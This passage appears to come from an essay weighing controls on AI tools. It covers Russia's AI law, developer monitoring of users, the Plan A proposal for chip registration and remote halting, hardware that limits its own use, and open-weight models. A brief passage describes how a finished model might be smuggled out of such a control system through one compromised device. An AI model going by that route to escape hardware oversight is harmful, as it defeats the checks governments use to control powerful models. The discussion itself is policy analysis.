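Russia's new AI law shows the difference. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, the law, in force since September 2026, offers developers of large models state support and possibly protected markets if their models conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law may well secure this conformity, because only four companies lead the field in Russia and all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. Anyone who thinks the law is bad should hope that Russians can easily get other models.

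*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* counts a developer's ability to monitor users as a protection against abuse. Gladstein sees it as a danger to a dissident planning a protest, because a government can demand the records or a spy can steal them. Both are right, and a company cannot easily build a system that watches only criminals. Monitoring may also fail to stop criminals. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI banned a Canadian user over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The company decided not to, and the user killed eight people months after the ban.

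### The case for controlling tools

The argument for controlling tools is strongest when applied to training AI models. The Soviet police licensed presses but left typewriters in people's homes, and a typewriter could reproduce any book. A laptop cannot train a leading AI model, so a government could leave household computers alone and still control who makes new leading models.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China do this together. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually include software that let either country halt them. Astral Codex Ten, which defends the plan, compares it to the rules for factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines. One such chip costs about $40,000. The largest successful training run spread across separate sites has reached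 about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised chips. According to the plan, using ordinary devices instead would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

Such a control might delay others by years instead of months. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a group limited to a thousandth of a leading developer's computing power would need about five years to reach the level of today's best models. Open-weight models catch up in three to seven months because large companies train them on many chips and then give them away. Plan A would ban training new ones after 2030. The real delay would be shorter than five years, since people could improve the models they had already downloaded.

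Some computing power would also escape control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips that can report on and limit their own use. Aarne and Petrie expect malicious actors to get hold of small amounts of computing power. They think governments could probably still control the most powerful models, because secretly training one takes a great many chips. But they add that smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one compromised device, after which anyone could copy it.

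### The case against

The case against control is stronger for models that people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that the risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on what the model adds to existing alternatives. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by that test there is little point in restricting a weaker model.

Gomes argues that restrictions can also make AI use harder to see. People who lose access to a monitored service may turn to a foreign one, or run a model at home, where nobody can detect abuse. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using banned AI tools. At Mikoyan's institute in Moscow, a strict ban on private photocopying raised the bribes but did not stop the copying. The survey gives no figure for how many employees obeyed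 the AI bans, so it does not show that the bans were useless.

Control of training would also give a few governments and companies great power over everyone else. Stanley worries that those few could filter what people learn, watch them and exclude anyone they disliked. Plan A tries to prevent this by making companies publish their research, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Even Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models but drop the rules that spread power. The blog also calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom".

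Finally, a control on the best tools may have to expand as ordinary ones improve. Plan A does not restrict phones and laptops for now. If their production seemed likely to roughly double from its present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, the plan would cap and tax them or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI. Buyers would not need a licence.

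Romania did license a household tool, the typewriter. Under a 1983 law that Pessimists Archive summarises, owners had to apply to the police for permission to keep their machines and hand in a sample of the type. The police could refuse anyone they considered a danger to public order, and owners could not lend their typewriters out or use them away from home. Romania had almost no samizdat, but it also had a much-feared secret police, so it is impossible to tell how much the licences contributed.
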